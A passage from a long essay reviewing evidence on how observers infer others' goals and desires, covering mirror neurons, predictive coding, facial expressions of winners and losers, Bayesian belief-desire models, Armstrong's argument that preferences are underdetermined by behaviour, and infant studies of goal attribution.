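Csibra argues that direct matching gets the order of events wrong. Because no two bodies are the same, an observer's motor system can't copy a movement exactly and has to do so at some level of description. Someone who watches a person pick up an apple with the whole hand, and then picks one up between finger and thumb, has copied the act of grasping but not the type of grip. When infants copy an adult who switches on a light with his forehead, they often use a cheek, nose or chin, and some kiss or bite the light.

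Choosing a level requires some interpretation of the action, and Csibra thinks this interpretation often includes the action's goal. On his account, the motor system works down from the goal to the movement so that the observer can predict what comes next. Jacob also argues that a prior representation of the intention enhances mirror activity. If they are right, observers mirror an action partly because they have already interpreted it, and we still need to know how they identified its goal.

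*Motor Representation in Goal Ascription* (Sinigaglia and Butterfill, 2015) offers a better defence of the motor system's role. It proposes that when an observer's motor system represents an outcome, such as grasping a particular box, this triggers the planning the observer would use to achieve it. The planning generates predictions about how the movement will unfold, and the paper conjectures that the representation weakens if these predictions fail. If so, the outcomes still represented will tend to be the action's actual goals, even though the motor system never represents anyone's intention.

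Their evidence includes eye movements. People watching a hand start to reach often look at its target before the hand arrives, and temporarily interfering with their motor abilities disrupts this early look. They also cite patients with apraxia, who have difficulty with skilled movements. Those with apraxia of the limbs were worse at recognising hand actions from their sounds, while those with apraxia of the face and mouth were worse at recognising mouth actions. This is good evidence that the motor system helps people to identify immediate outcomes. But a failed prediction can rule out one outcome in favour of another only if the two would lead us to expect different movements.

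### Predictive coding

Kilner, Friston and Frith (2007), in *Predictive coding*, start from this difficulty. A man who suddenly waves his arm in the street may be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp. They compare working back from the movement to finding a number from its square, which doesn't show whether the number was positive or negative. They propose that the brain runs from causes to effects instead, in a hierarchy of levels:

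1. The observer starts with an expectation about the person's intention, which comes partly from the context.
2. The intention predicts an immediate goal, the goal predicts motor commands, and the commands predict a visible movement. The observer makes these predictions with the model that he uses to control his own body.
3. At each level, the brain compares the prediction with the activity it finds there. The difference is the prediction error.
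4. The errors travel back up and change the expectations, which produce new predictions. This continues until the errors are as small as possible over all the levels together.

Kilner and colleagues point out that this is formally equivalent to a kind of Bayesian inference. In a simple case with a single measurement of the movement, we can write the total error for an intention i as

E(i) = (k − kᵢ)² / 2σ² − ln P(i)

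k is the wrist height the observer sees, kᵢ is the height expected under the intention, σ is how much such heights usually vary, and P(i) is the prior probability of the intention. The last term is larger for less probable intentions. Suppose the friend sees the man's wrist at 15 cm, σ is 2 cm, and beforehand the friend thinks the man is as likely to pour the beer for a guest as to drink it himself. If the man is going to drink it, the friend puts the odds at nine to one that he is a contented drinker rather than a struggling one.

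| Intention | Prior | Predicted height | Error from the movement | Error from the prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink, contentedly | 0.45 | 16 cm | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Drink, against his own resolve | 0.05 | 16 cm | 0.125 | 3.00 | 3.12 |
| Pour for the guest | 0.50 | 12 cm | 1.125 | 0.69 | 1.82 |

The movement multiplies the odds of drinking over pouring by about 2.7. The predicted height is the same for both drinkers, so whatever height the friend sees, the error is the same for both and the odds between them stay at nine to one.

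Kilner and colleagues accept this consequence. If Jekyll and Hyde move identically, the movement can't be used to distinguish them in their model, but an operating theatre makes an intention to cure more probable. The model finds the most likely intention given the observer's priors, so it would give the wrong result for a cruel surgeon who moved like a kind one. This moves the underdetermination problem to the priors, whose origin is a separate question. The model also partly keeps the premise of direct matching, because the observer predicts other people's movements using his own motor system, with some adjustment.

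Some recordings support a role for context. *Learning to understand others' actions* describes F5 neurons that fired when a monkey saw a grasping hand disappear behind a screen, so they can't have been responding only to the sight of the grasp. *Predicting the Future* (2005) describes a brain-scanning experiment by Marco Iacoboni and colleagues, who showed people a hand grasping a mug at a table laid for tea or at one with the remains of a finished snack. They concluded that the mirror system tracks intentions as well as actions. But if the grasp is the same at both tables, an observer can tell drinking from clearing up only by what is on the table and what people usually do there.

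### What single neurons respond to

Direct matching also implies that a mirror neuron's activity means the same thing whether the animal acts or watches. The evidence from monkeys is mixed. Pomper, Shams and colleagues, in *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails in macaque ventral premotor mirror neurons*, report that most of these cells code observed and executed actions differently. *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex mirror neurons* reports that, in two macaques, premotor area F5 as a whole represented grasps similarly whether the animals performed or watched them. The two results may be compatible, since a group of cells can represent an action similarly in both conditions even if few of the individual cells do.

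Recordings from single neurons in people are rare. *Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions in human posterior parietal and motor cortex* (Bougou, Gamez and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from two people with tetraplegia who had electrodes implanted in the motor cortex and superior parietal lobule, an area near the top of the brain. The participants either tried to lift, slide or rotate an object with one hand or watched a video of the same action.

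| | Motor cortex | Superior parietal lobule |
|---|---|---|
| Units recorded | 1,341 | 858 |
| Responded to intended actions | 45.3% | 46.0% |
| Responded to observed actions | 11.4% | 26.2% |
| Responded to both, as a share of those that responded to either | 12.4% | 35.4% |

A unit is a single neuron or a few that the electrode couldn't separate. A classifier using activity from the parietal area could identify which of the three actions a participant was watching up to 85% of the time, compared with 55% for the motor cortex. A classifier trained on parietal activity during observation also identified intended actions up to 93% of the time, which is good evidence that the area has a shared code for observed and intended actions.

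One participant was then instructed to perform an action while a video showed either the same action or a different one. When he only had to follow the instruction, Bougou and colleagues couldn't detect the video's action from activity in either area. When he also had to report afterwards what the video had shown, they could identify which hand and action it showed from parietal activity 53% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The motor cortex still showed only the instructed action. When he only had to watch the video, accuracy from parietal activity was 66%. His parietal area therefore encoded observed actions only when they mattered to the task, which counts against the idea that people automatically mirror whatever they see.

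These results don't rule out all motor resonance. Electrical signals pooled over many cells in the motor cortex responded clearly to observed actions. The participants couldn't make the movements they watched, and the study didn't cover the ventral premotor cortex, where researchers first found mirror neurons in monkeys. Even the shared parietal code represents lifting, sliding and rotating, not the person's purpose in doing them.

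### Disrupting the link between movement and intention

Brain recordings can't show whether an observer needs the recorded activity. Patri, Cavallo and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Disruption of the Inferior Parietal Lobule Impairs the Ability to Attribute Intention to Action*, tested this with magnetic pulses that temporarily reduce activity in a small brain area. Sixteen people watched pairs of reaches for a bottle and judged which reach was for drinking or which was for pouring. They did this after stimulation of the left inferior parietal lobule, after stimulation of part of the left inferior frontal gyrus, and without stimulation.

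Without stimulation they were right about 57% of the time. After parietal stimulation they did no better than chance, while frontal stimulation made no reliable difference. Another 19 people watched the same films and judged which reach had the higher wrist. They were right about 82% of the time without stimulation, and parietal stimulation had no significant effect on their accuracy. So after parietal stimulation people could still see the difference in the movements but could no longer use it to tell drinking from pouring.

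Patri and colleagues then compared encoding with readout on each trial. After parietal stimulation, observers' answers depended on the movements as strongly as before, and observers gave the same share of their attention to informative features. But they more often took those features as evidence for the wrong intention. The share of trials on which the readout pointed to the correct intention fell from 64% to about half.

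This result comes very close to the test for relocation, because the films stayed the same and a change in the observers altered which intentions they saw. It doesn't show that observers make inferences, since a bent spring would also make a bathroom scale give wrong readings, and a scale makes no inferences. Accuracy before stimulation was also only 57%, so the stimulation removed a small advantage over guessing.

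Experiments that disrupted the left inferior frontal gyrus have produced conflicting evidence about whether it helps people identify intentions. Thompson, Bird and Catmur's conclusion is the title of their paper, *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*. Tidoni and Candidi describe earlier experiments in which disrupting the gyrus made people worse at telling truthful actions from deceptive ones, while disrupting an area associated with reasoning about minds did not. But the truthful and deceptive actions involved slightly different movements, so people may have needed the gyrus only to see that difference.

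### What the route can show

Evidence of this kind can help settle how observers identify a goal. If motor activity reliably came before any sign that the observer had identified the goal, and disrupting that activity prevented the observer from identifying it, that would favour direct matching over Csibra's account. Recordings can also show whether context changes the brain's response to the same movement, and whether observers use the same process for their own actions and other people's.

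None of this would show that the goal observers settle on is the only one that fits. Suppose that, within a tenth of a second of the man's reach, every observer's motor system responded as it does when the observer reaches for a drink. They would all agree that he was about to drink, and they might be right. But the response would be just as fast and as widely shared if he reached for the bottle in the same way to pour it away. Patri and colleagues also found no significant change in people's confidence after parietal stimulation, although those people could no longer tell the intentions apart.

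Recording from the person who acts is more promising, because it adds evidence beyond behaviour. Bougou and colleagues trained a classifier on parietal activity that identified which action their participants intended up to 99% of the time, although the participants couldn't carry it out. However, they could train it only because they had told the participants what to intend and assumed that they complied. To train a classifier to detect wanting to stay sober, they would already need to know which drinkers want to.

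## Experiments on faces, voices and posture as evidence of what people want

A friend can see the beer drinker's face without measuring his brain activity, but to use it as evidence of what he wants, the friend has to know how faces change when people get what they want and when they don't. Psychologists have studied this for decades and found a real connection, but it is much weaker than most people assume. Expressions help most when the observer already knows what has happened and what people in that situation usually hope for.

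### How often the expected face appears

Many people believe that each common emotion has its own facial expression, such as a smile for happiness or a scowl for anger. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for this belief and separated two questions. One is reliability, or how often the expected expression appears when someone has the emotion. The other is specificity, or how rarely it appears when they don't. An observer needs to know both to infer an emotion from an expression.

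A meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 47 studies with 3,599 participants measured reliability, meaning how often the expected face accompanied an emotion. The average was 19% of the time, ranging from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. The strength of the expression correlated with the measured emotion at 0.32. There was no overall figure for specificity, because most studies didn't report how often the face appeared without the emotion.

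Later figures are similar. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for complete expressions, 0.23 when partial ones also counted, and a correlation of 0.30 between the intensity of the emotion and that of the facial expression. It concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It notes that the association is up to one and a half times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and argues that it would have been larger if the analysis had included studies that compare the same person at different times.

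Both sides have a point. A correlation of 0.30 is large for social psychology, and it is good evidence for the reply's claim that feelings affect faces. But an observer at a kitchen table needs to know about one man on one evening, and a correlation of that size is a weak guide to any one person. Suppose feelings and expressions both follow a bell curve, and we use faces to sort people into those who feel an emotion more strongly than average and those who feel it less strongly. We would put about 60% of people in the right group, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

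The missing figures on specificity matter even more. Suppose a man is angry on 10% of the occasions we see him, and scowls on 23% of those. If he scowls on only 2% of other occasions, a scowl raises the probability that he is angry from 10% to 56%. If he also scowls whenever he concentrates, which brings his scowling to 10% of other occasions, a scowl raises the probability to only 20%. We can't tell from most of the studies which case is typical.

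The Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes as well as lifting the mouth, shows how specificity can fail. Psychologists have often treated it as a sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second smiled this way, and all eight in the first were interacting with someone when they did. Whether a winner was facing an audience predicted the smile better than how happy he said he was. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* reviews the research cited for the older view and finds no study that clearly supports treating these smiles purely as signs of positive feeling.

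Defenders of shared expressions, such as Keltner, Tracy and colleagues (2019) in *What Basic Emotion Theory Really Says*, object that critics focus narrowly on six emotions and neglect other evidence. Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, in *Debate*, accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They also look for distinctive signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch, and in how an expression unfolds over time. This is a reasonable development of the theory, but in making it they also concede that a face alone may not be enough.

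In a study that Bownds (2020) discusses, Alan Cowen and colleagues applied machine learning to six million videos of everyday life from 144 countries, to find out whether particular expressions go with particular settings, such as weddings or sporting competitions. They found that each of 16 kinds of expression had its own pattern of settings. This is strong evidence that faces carry information about what is going on around a person, but weaker evidence about what the person wants, since a guest who smiles at a wedding may be delighted or may wish it weren't happening. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes an analysis in which actors, whose job is to make feelings legible, portrayed the same emotion with many different faces, and in which similar faces didn't reliably go with the same emotion.

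Barrett and colleagues also raise a problem with all this research. To test whether a scowl expresses anger, researchers first have to know who is angry, and they have no objective way of telling. Blood pressure, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry. Researchers therefore rely on participants' reports, other observers' opinions, or their own judgement that a situation would make anyone angry. In a well-known 1983 experiment, babies scowled when an adult took a biscuit from them, and the researchers described the scowl as an expression of anger. Years later, some of the same team decided that such faces show distress more generally.

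That revision matters less for finding out what someone wants. The baby seems to have wanted the biscuit whether it was angry or just distressed. To infer reward, an observer only needs to know whether the person finds an outcome good or bad, which psychologists call the valence of the emotion. Valence looks much easier to read from a face than the difference between anger and disgust.

### Winning and losing at tennis

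In *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions* (2012), Hillel Aviezer, Yaacov Trope and Alexander Todorov found that it can be hard to tell from a face even whether an emotion is positive or negative. They collected 176 photographs of tennis players reacting to a tournament point, half of whom had won it and half of whom had lost it. One group of 15 people saw only the faces, a second saw only the bodies, and a third saw both. The participants rated each player's emotion from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive), with 5 as neutral. People who saw the bodies, with or without the faces, could tell winners from losers, but those who saw only the faces rated both as equally negative.

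The participants did not realise how little they learned from the faces. According to Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), 53% of those who saw both face and body said they had relied on the face. When the researchers described the pictures to another group without showing them, 80% said they would judge by the face alone and nobody chose the body alone. This is a problem for any argument that treats our impression of seeing emotions in faces as evidence that we do see them, because here that impression was strong and mostly wrong.

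Tennis players are a good test of whether faces reveal what people find rewarding, because we can be nearly certain that they want to win the point. An observer who didn't know this and tried to infer the aim of tennis from the ratings of the players' faces would conclude that players dislike winning points about as much as losing them.

The winners' and losers' faces may still have differed. In *Thrill of Victory or Agony of Defeat?* (Aviezer, Messinger and colleagues, 2015), a trained coder recorded four movements in each face without seeing the body or knowing who had won.

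| Movement | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 27.3% | 10.2% |
| Mouth stretched open | 53.4% | 31.8% |
| Eyes narrowed by raised cheeks | 52.3% | 39.8% |
| Brows lowered | 45.5% | 36.4% |

The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. A statistical model using the first two rows correctly identified 65.3% of the players as winners or losers. In the terms used for reaching and grasping, the faces encoded the outcome to some extent, but viewers didn't read it out.

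A smile was about 2.7 times as likely from a winning player as from a losing one. This is almost exactly the ratio in the invented example of Ruth, who smiled with probability 0.8 at a drink she liked and 0.3 at one she didn't, so a smile is equally strong evidence in both cases. The absence of a smile is much weaker evidence about the players than about Ruth. It lowers the probability of a win only from 0.5 to 0.45, because most winners didn't smile either, whereas it would lower the probability that Ruth likes the drink from 0.5 to 0.22. An observer would therefore learn something from the fifth of the photographs that show a smile and almost nothing from the rest.

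Aviezer and colleagues then told 25 participants, correctly, that the more expressive faces were more likely to be reactions to something good. They told another 25 the opposite, and gave a third group no hint. None of the groups could tell winners from losers, and the two groups with opposite hints gave the same pictures nearly the same ratings. This suggests that how positive a face looks is hard to change by argument. However, the hint didn't mention smiles or open mouths, so people might do better after more specific training.

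Other experiments suggest that viewers can use a little of the information under easier conditions. In *Can Perceivers Differentiate Intense Facial Expressions?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), people first rated similar photographs one at a time on a seven-point scale. The intense faces of winners and losers scored 3.06 and 2.94, which is no real difference. When 36 students then saw a winner and a loser side by side, they correctly identified which was which 63% of the time. Part of this improvement comes from being able to compare the two faces. On the standard model of such judgements, a person who judges 63% of pairs correctly would judge 59% of single faces correctly.

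Milder expressions, taken from the second after the peak, were much clearer. Winners scored 4.54 and losers 2.08, and students picked correctly in 83% of pairs. But Huang and colleagues chose the milder faces because they contained movements typical of positive or negative emotion. Like the results from selected films of reaching, these results therefore don't show how well people read an ordinary sample.

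Xiao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Can We Distinguish Emotions from Faces?*, found that 32 students could tell whether tennis players had won or lost from 89% of bodies and 66% of faces. They discount the figure for faces because students tended to see every face as a loser's, and were right about 92% of the losing faces but only 39% of the winning ones. That bias can't be the whole explanation, because students who saw no difference would have called winners losers as often as they did losers, and these students did so for at most 61% of winning faces. The experiment used only nine faces, so the difference may come from one or two unusual photographs. Xiao and colleagues also found that a face shown too briefly to notice could change how fast people responded to a winning or losing body, so some of the information may influence viewers without affecting their judgements.

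When researchers put a winner's face on a loser's body, or the reverse, viewers generally went by the body. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, only 18 of 192 judgements of such pictures agreed with the face. The body can also change how the face looks. In *Face-body integration of intense emotional expressions of victory and defeat*, participants rated faces on matching bodies at 6.82 for winners and 3.78 for losers, but when the bodies were swapped, winning and losing faces got almost the same rating. A viewer who thinks he reads a player's face and then confirms it from the posture may therefore be counting the posture twice.

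The finding about bodies has held up well. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 studies, including the 2012 one, and again found its main result, that people rate winning bodies more positively than losing ones, in a sample of 14. They only tried to repeat positive findings, so they did not test the failure to read faces. Pillaud, Chassaing-Monjou and Cottin (2026), in *I react to bodies but not faces*, ran five more experiments and again found the effect on ratings of valence. FORRT's *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions*, an entry in a database of replications, classes their results as mixed because they only partly extended the effect to other tasks.

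Bodies are better guides perhaps partly because a raised fist is a gesture with a known meaning. Xiao and colleagues suggest that athletes may exaggerate their expressions to encourage their supporters or frighten their opponents, and the same could be true of their gestures. If so, the body is informative because players want people to know that they are pleased. It would be a much poorer guide to a poker player, or to the man in the kitchen if he doesn't want his friend to know that he is ashamed of drinking.

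### From a reaction to its cause

In the tennis studies, viewers judge a feeling, but in daily life we often use a reaction to work out what has happened. If a woman's face falls as she reads a message, we guess that she has had bad news. Wu, Sheppard and Mitchell call this retrodiction in *Interpreting signals in other people's behavior to sense things about them*. They recommend it as a research method because it avoids the circularity that troubled Barrett and colleagues. Researchers can check what happened to a person because they arranged it, but they can't independently check what she felt. Asking her assumes that she knows, can put it into words and is being honest.

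In a 2012 experiment of this kind, Dhanya Pillai, Elizabeth Sheppard and Peter Mitchell filmed people's reactions as a researcher behaved towards them in one of four ways. Another 35 people watched only the reactions and identified the researcher's behaviour more often than they would have by guessing. Since the people on film weren't acting, this is better evidence about everyday life than experiments with posed faces, which fit the expected patterns more closely than spontaneous ones do. Wu and colleagues warn that observers tend to interpret subtle expressions as negative, a bias that can be mistaken for skill, as the goalkeepers' suspicion could.

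However, a reaction depends on both what happened and what the person wanted, so the same face can fit several combinations. If the woman's face falls because her team won, she may have bet on the other side. We can work out the event from her face only if we assume that she wants what most people want, as experiments on retrodiction do. To work out what she wants, we have to know the event, so research on desires has to supply it.

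Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, studied observers who know the event. Their observers learn how much money someone has won in a simple gambling game, see the person's face, and judge how the person feels. In the model, the outcome o causes an emotion e, which causes a facial expression f, so the probability of the emotion is

P(e | o, f) ∝ P(f | e) P(e | o)

The last term represents what observers think people generally feel after such an outcome. It depends on the amount won, how that compares with what the player could have expected, and how close he came to doing better. Winning $100 is exciting for someone who expected $50 but disappointing for someone who expected $200. If an observer sees a poor result and thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the player is pleased, a smile raises that chance to 0.4, using the same probabilities as for Ruth's smile. It goes no higher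 because the observer still takes the poor result into account.

This model matched people's judgements better than rival models in which observers rely only on the face or only on the situation. A further experiment replaced the faces with things the players said, and the model fitted those judgements well too. These results show how observers combine evidence, but not that observers are right, because the model was tested against the observers' judgements, with no independent measure of what any player felt.

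The model also can't infer an unusual goal, because it is built on the assumption that players like winning money. If a player smiles after losing, the model can infer only that he is pleased despite the result, not that he may have been trying to lose, like Alice when she plays poker to charm Bob. Ong and colleagues mention that goals could be added to the model.

### What a face adds to a choice

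In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (2018), Yang Wu, Chris Baker, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz varied whether a person wanted an outcome, whether she expected it and whether she caused it, and asked observers to infer her desires and beliefs from her reactions. For example, suppose Ruth is at a hotel breakfast with two unlabelled pots, one of tea and one of coffee. A waiter fills her cup from one, and it turns out to be tea.

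| Ruth wants | Ruth expects | Her face as the waiter lifts the pot | Her face when she sees tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Tea | pleased | pleased |
| Tea | Coffee | displeased | pleased |
| Coffee | Coffee | pleased | displeased |
| Coffee | Tea | displeased | displeased |

An observer can tell which drink she wants from the last column alone, but needs both faces to work out what she expected. People's judgements followed this pattern. They correctly inferred the person's desires in every version of the experiment, but when she had only watched the outcome happen, how well they inferred her beliefs depended on whether they saw her reaction to the expected outcome as well as the actual one.

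Now suppose Ruth fills her own cup, again with tea. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she wants tea and knew which pot it was in, or wants coffee and picked the wrong pot. Assuming that people choose what they want can't separate these explanations, because she is trying to get what she wants in both, but her face when she sees the tea can. If the observer starts with odds of four to one that she wanted tea, and smiles are as informative as in the earlier example, seeing no smile raises the probability that she wanted coffee from 20% to 47%. If people at breakfast smiled as rarely as the tennis players, it would rise only to 24%. A look of surprise would also help to reveal the mistake, but of the six emotions that Durán and Fernández-Dols examined, surprise had the weakest connection with its expected facial expression.

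Observers failed to recover a person's beliefs when her action made little sense given what she wanted and believed, even though they had seen her face both when she acted and when she saw the result. For example, if Ruth poured the drink herself in the bottom row of the table, she would look displeased as she lifted the pot and again when she saw the tea, which would suggest that she wanted coffee and knew she was pouring tea. A Bayesian model that combined actions with expressions matched observers' judgements throughout, with correlations of 0.95 or more. Such a model gives a low probability to people acting against their own wants, so it counts the action as evidence against the reading that the faces suggest, and may reject that reading even when it is correct.

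The model therefore has to assume that people usually choose well given their beliefs, that they look pleased when they get what they want, and that only a few outcomes are possible. We can't infer these premises from the faces and actions. If we reverse the first two together, we get the reversed reading of Ruth again, which still fits everything the observer sees.

Observers also have to decide which wants to consider. In 2023 Sean Dae Houlihan and colleagues modelled how people predict the emotions of contestants on a television game show, where two players secretly choose whether to share a pot of money or try to steal it. Their model infers a player's beliefs and preferences from the choice, works out whether the result satisfied them, and predicts 20 emotions, including guilt, relief and envy. It matched people's predictions only when it included wanting a fair result and a good reputation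 as well as wanting money. So an observer who considers only money may see that a player who stole the pot looks unhappy and conclude that he hoped for a larger one, when he got the money he wanted and is ashamed of how he got it.

Expressions can distinguish success from failure, and an expected result from a surprising one, where a record of choices often can't. But the tennis studies could measure how much a face reveals only because everyone knows that players want to win, and the model of the gamblers has a desire for money built in. Observers don't know in advance what the man in the kitchen wants. If he looks unhappy as he reaches for the beer and unhappy after the first mouthful, he may be losing a struggle to stay sober, which would put him in the bottom row of the table. The experiments suggest that observers are most likely to misread cases in that row, because they expect people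 to act on what they want. A friend with that expectation may conclude that he is unhappy because the beer is warm.

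## Evidence from infants, cultures and other species on where observers' assumptions come from

Most people who watch the man in the kitchen assume that he acts on what he wants. They can't have learned this from behaviour alone, because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that his behaviour fits the opposite assumption equally well. They may have inherited the assumption, or acquired it from their own actions or from the people who brought them up. Studies of infants help to show which assumptions come first, and studies of people watching someone unlike themselves, such as a person from another culture, an autistic person or a monkey, help to show where those assumptions fail.

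### Armstrong's shared modules

In *Is my result wrong?*, Armstrong answers the objection that people seem to do what the theorem rules out. Ruth's friends, for example, work out what she wants by watching her, she usually agrees with them, and they can use their conclusions to predict what she will do.

Armstrong's explanation is that evolution has given people two mental modules. An empathy module, E, estimates what someone wants from the person's history, and a prediction module, P, turns the estimate into a forecast of behaviour. He thinks these modules vary little between people, because evolution is lazy. So for two friends, A and B,

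E_A(h) ≈ E_B(h) ≈ E_Ruth(h*)

where h is what the friends have seen Ruth do and h* is her own record, which includes deliberations that only she knows about. The friends agree with each other and with Ruth because all three use nearly the same module. Armstrong adds that this gives the friends approximate access to the models in Ruth's own head, although they have seen only her behaviour.

If he is right, Ruth's agreement with her friends is weaker confirmation than it seems, because a mistake built into everyone's empathy module would lead them all to the same wrong answer. Successful predictions don't remove this doubt, because the prediction module evolved to work with the empathy module. A species whose empathy module reversed everyone's wants could predict behaviour just as well if its prediction module was built to predict that people act against the wants attributed to them.

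Armstrong expects the modules to work in typical situations and to fail for beings unlike us, such as people who have radically modified their own minds. His poker example shows what the modules exclude. We would normally expect to learn whether Alice wants money or Bob by seeing how she responds when Bob flirts with her, or what she tells her closest friends. *Figuring out what Alice wants* points out that the theorem also allows an Alice who wants Bob but behaves in every situation like one who wants money. We ignore this Alice because she doesn't fit our model of a human being.

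The shared assumption that other people are like oneself could come from reward learning rather than from a module that evolved for the purpose. Conjecture's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* proposes that brains learn to predict which of their own states will be rewarding, and that empathy arises by default from this learning. *Against empathy-by-default* disputes this, partly because a brain that treated another person's meal as its own would soon find that no food had arrived, and would learn to tell the two apart. On both accounts the observer relies on other people being like him, but they differ on how he came to do so.

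### A stance or a real pattern

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, goes further and denies that a person's preferences are a fact about them. He calls them an interpretation that we choose for some purpose, and says they feel like a fact because we all adopt this interpretation instinctively. People once applied the same instinct to the weather. "Thor is angry" is a more complex explanation of lightning than electromagnetism, but it comes more easily to a human brain. Armstrong thinks an artificial intelligence that could predict people perfectly might conclude that they are fully rational, and that the AI "would not be wrong".

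In the discussion of *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a commenter, Veedrac, objects that anyone who denies that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony is mistaken about the world. He compares preferences to temperature, arguing that being free to choose a scale whose numbers rise or fall as things get hotter doesn't make heat subjective. Armstrong replies that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us, and that it is enough for us to have them from our own point of view.

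The comparison with temperature works for reward functions that differ only in scale, but not for the two columns of the beer drinker's table, which imply different kinds of help. Veedrac makes a stronger point when he says that people are not arbitrary programs, and that an observer who fully understood their feelings would know more than their behaviour. Armstrong's theorem is about behaviour, so it doesn't show that such an observer would be unable to choose between the columns. But this observer would be using evidence from inside the person and a premise about which feelings show what the person wants.

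The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes a middle position in *Real Patterns* (1991). He counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. His example is a picture of 900 dots that form five black bars with some stray dots. "Five bars, with these exceptions" takes less space than listing every dot. Talk of what people want and believe passes a similar test, because it lets us predict their behaviour with little effort. Dennett contrasts it with astrology, whose followers also see elaborate patterns but can't make money by betting on them.

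Observers may need training to see a real pattern, so the need for training doesn't show that they are making the pattern up. Expert chess players can accurately reproduce a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Novices find both kinds of position equally hard.

This explains why Ruth's friends do better than astrologers, but not why their reading is better than the reversed one, which makes the same predictions and takes about as long to state. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person can be equally good, with no further fact to decide between them. In his example, Brown and Jones both predict a woman called Ella well on the whole, but only Brown expects her to kill herself. Even if she does, Jones can count it among the exceptions they both allowed for. Dennett may be right about some cases like this, but then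 the pattern in Ella's behaviour is real and still doesn't settle what she wanted.

### What infants make of a reach

Infants are useful because researchers can test them before they have had much chance to learn. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed six- and nine-month-olds a person reaching repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. After the toys changed places, the infants looked longer when the person reached to the same place as before, for the other toy, than when she reached for the same toy in its new place. Since infants look longer at events that surprise them, Woodward concluded that they expected her to go for the same toy.

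That conclusion depends on a linking assumption about looking that isn't entirely secure. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* reports that measuring how long infants look at an action can give results that conflict with measuring where they look in anticipation of it. Still, the same pattern of looking has appeared in many versions of the experiment.

The first part of Woodward's experiment is a small case of underdetermination. The person might want the bear or might want to touch whatever is on the left. Both goals fit the reaches the infants saw, so the older infants must have brought something to the experiment that favoured the bear. In earlier studies, three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things, looked equally long at both tests.

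Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, tried to find out why. Three-month-olds might not see reaching as aimed at anything, or they might see it as having a goal without assuming whether that goal is usually an object or a place. The researchers varied what infants saw before the test. In most of the experiments, a person reached for a toy, which changed colour when he touched it. In the last one, he looked away and let the back of his hand drop onto the toy.

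| What infants saw first | Looking time, new object in a familiar place | Looking time, familiar object in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for one object in one place | 22.0 s | 22.0 s |
| Reaches for one object in two places | 13.2 s | 9.5 s |
| Reaches for two objects in one place | 7.3 s | 13.2 s |
| The same, but with a new path and a change of hand at the test | 9.3 s | 15.0 s |
| A hand dropping onto one object in two places | 11.4 s | 11.6 s |

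The times in the top row are longer partly because those infants came to the laboratory, while the rest watched at home. The differences in the middle three rows were statistically reliable. Infants who saw the person follow one object around were more surprised when he took another, and infants who saw him keep to one place were more surprised when he left it. Infants formed no such expectation from the dropping hand, so they weren't just noting which toy changed colour.

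For example, suppose an infant expects people to act on their goal in 80% of reaches. While the bear stays on the left, wanting the bear and wanting the left-hand place predict the same reaches, so seeing more of them doesn't change the odds between the two goals. Once the toys have swapped, a reach for the bear is four times as likely if the person wants the bear than if they want the left-hand place. Three such reaches turn even odds into 64 to one. An older infant who starts with odds of nine to one that the goal is an object rather than a place would expect the person to want the bear even before the toys swap.

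The top row of the table, compared with Woodward's result, meets the test for relocation because observers of different ages saw different goals in much the same reaches. Between three and six months, infants seem to acquire the assumption that reaching is for objects. They could have learned it from what people do, since people often reach for objects that move around. But the three-month-olds already assumed that a controlled reach has some goal and that the person will keep pursuing it. Without those assumptions, they would have learned nothing from seeing the bear change places.

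Infants may also attribute likes more readily than dislikes. Someone who always picks the bear over the ball might like the bear or dislike the ball. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) showed seven-month-olds a hand that consistently approached or avoided an object, and found evidence that the infants represented approach goals but not avoidance goals. Such an observer would see the person as liking the bear even if they only disliked the ball.

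### Efficiency and cost

György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues studied what infants assume about how a goal leads to a movement. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, describes animations in which a ball jumped over an obstacle to reach another ball. After infants had lost interest, the obstacle disappeared. The ball then either made the same jump, which was now unnecessary, or went straight across. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer at the familiar jump. Infants who had first seen the ball jump with the obstacle behind it, out of its way, did not.

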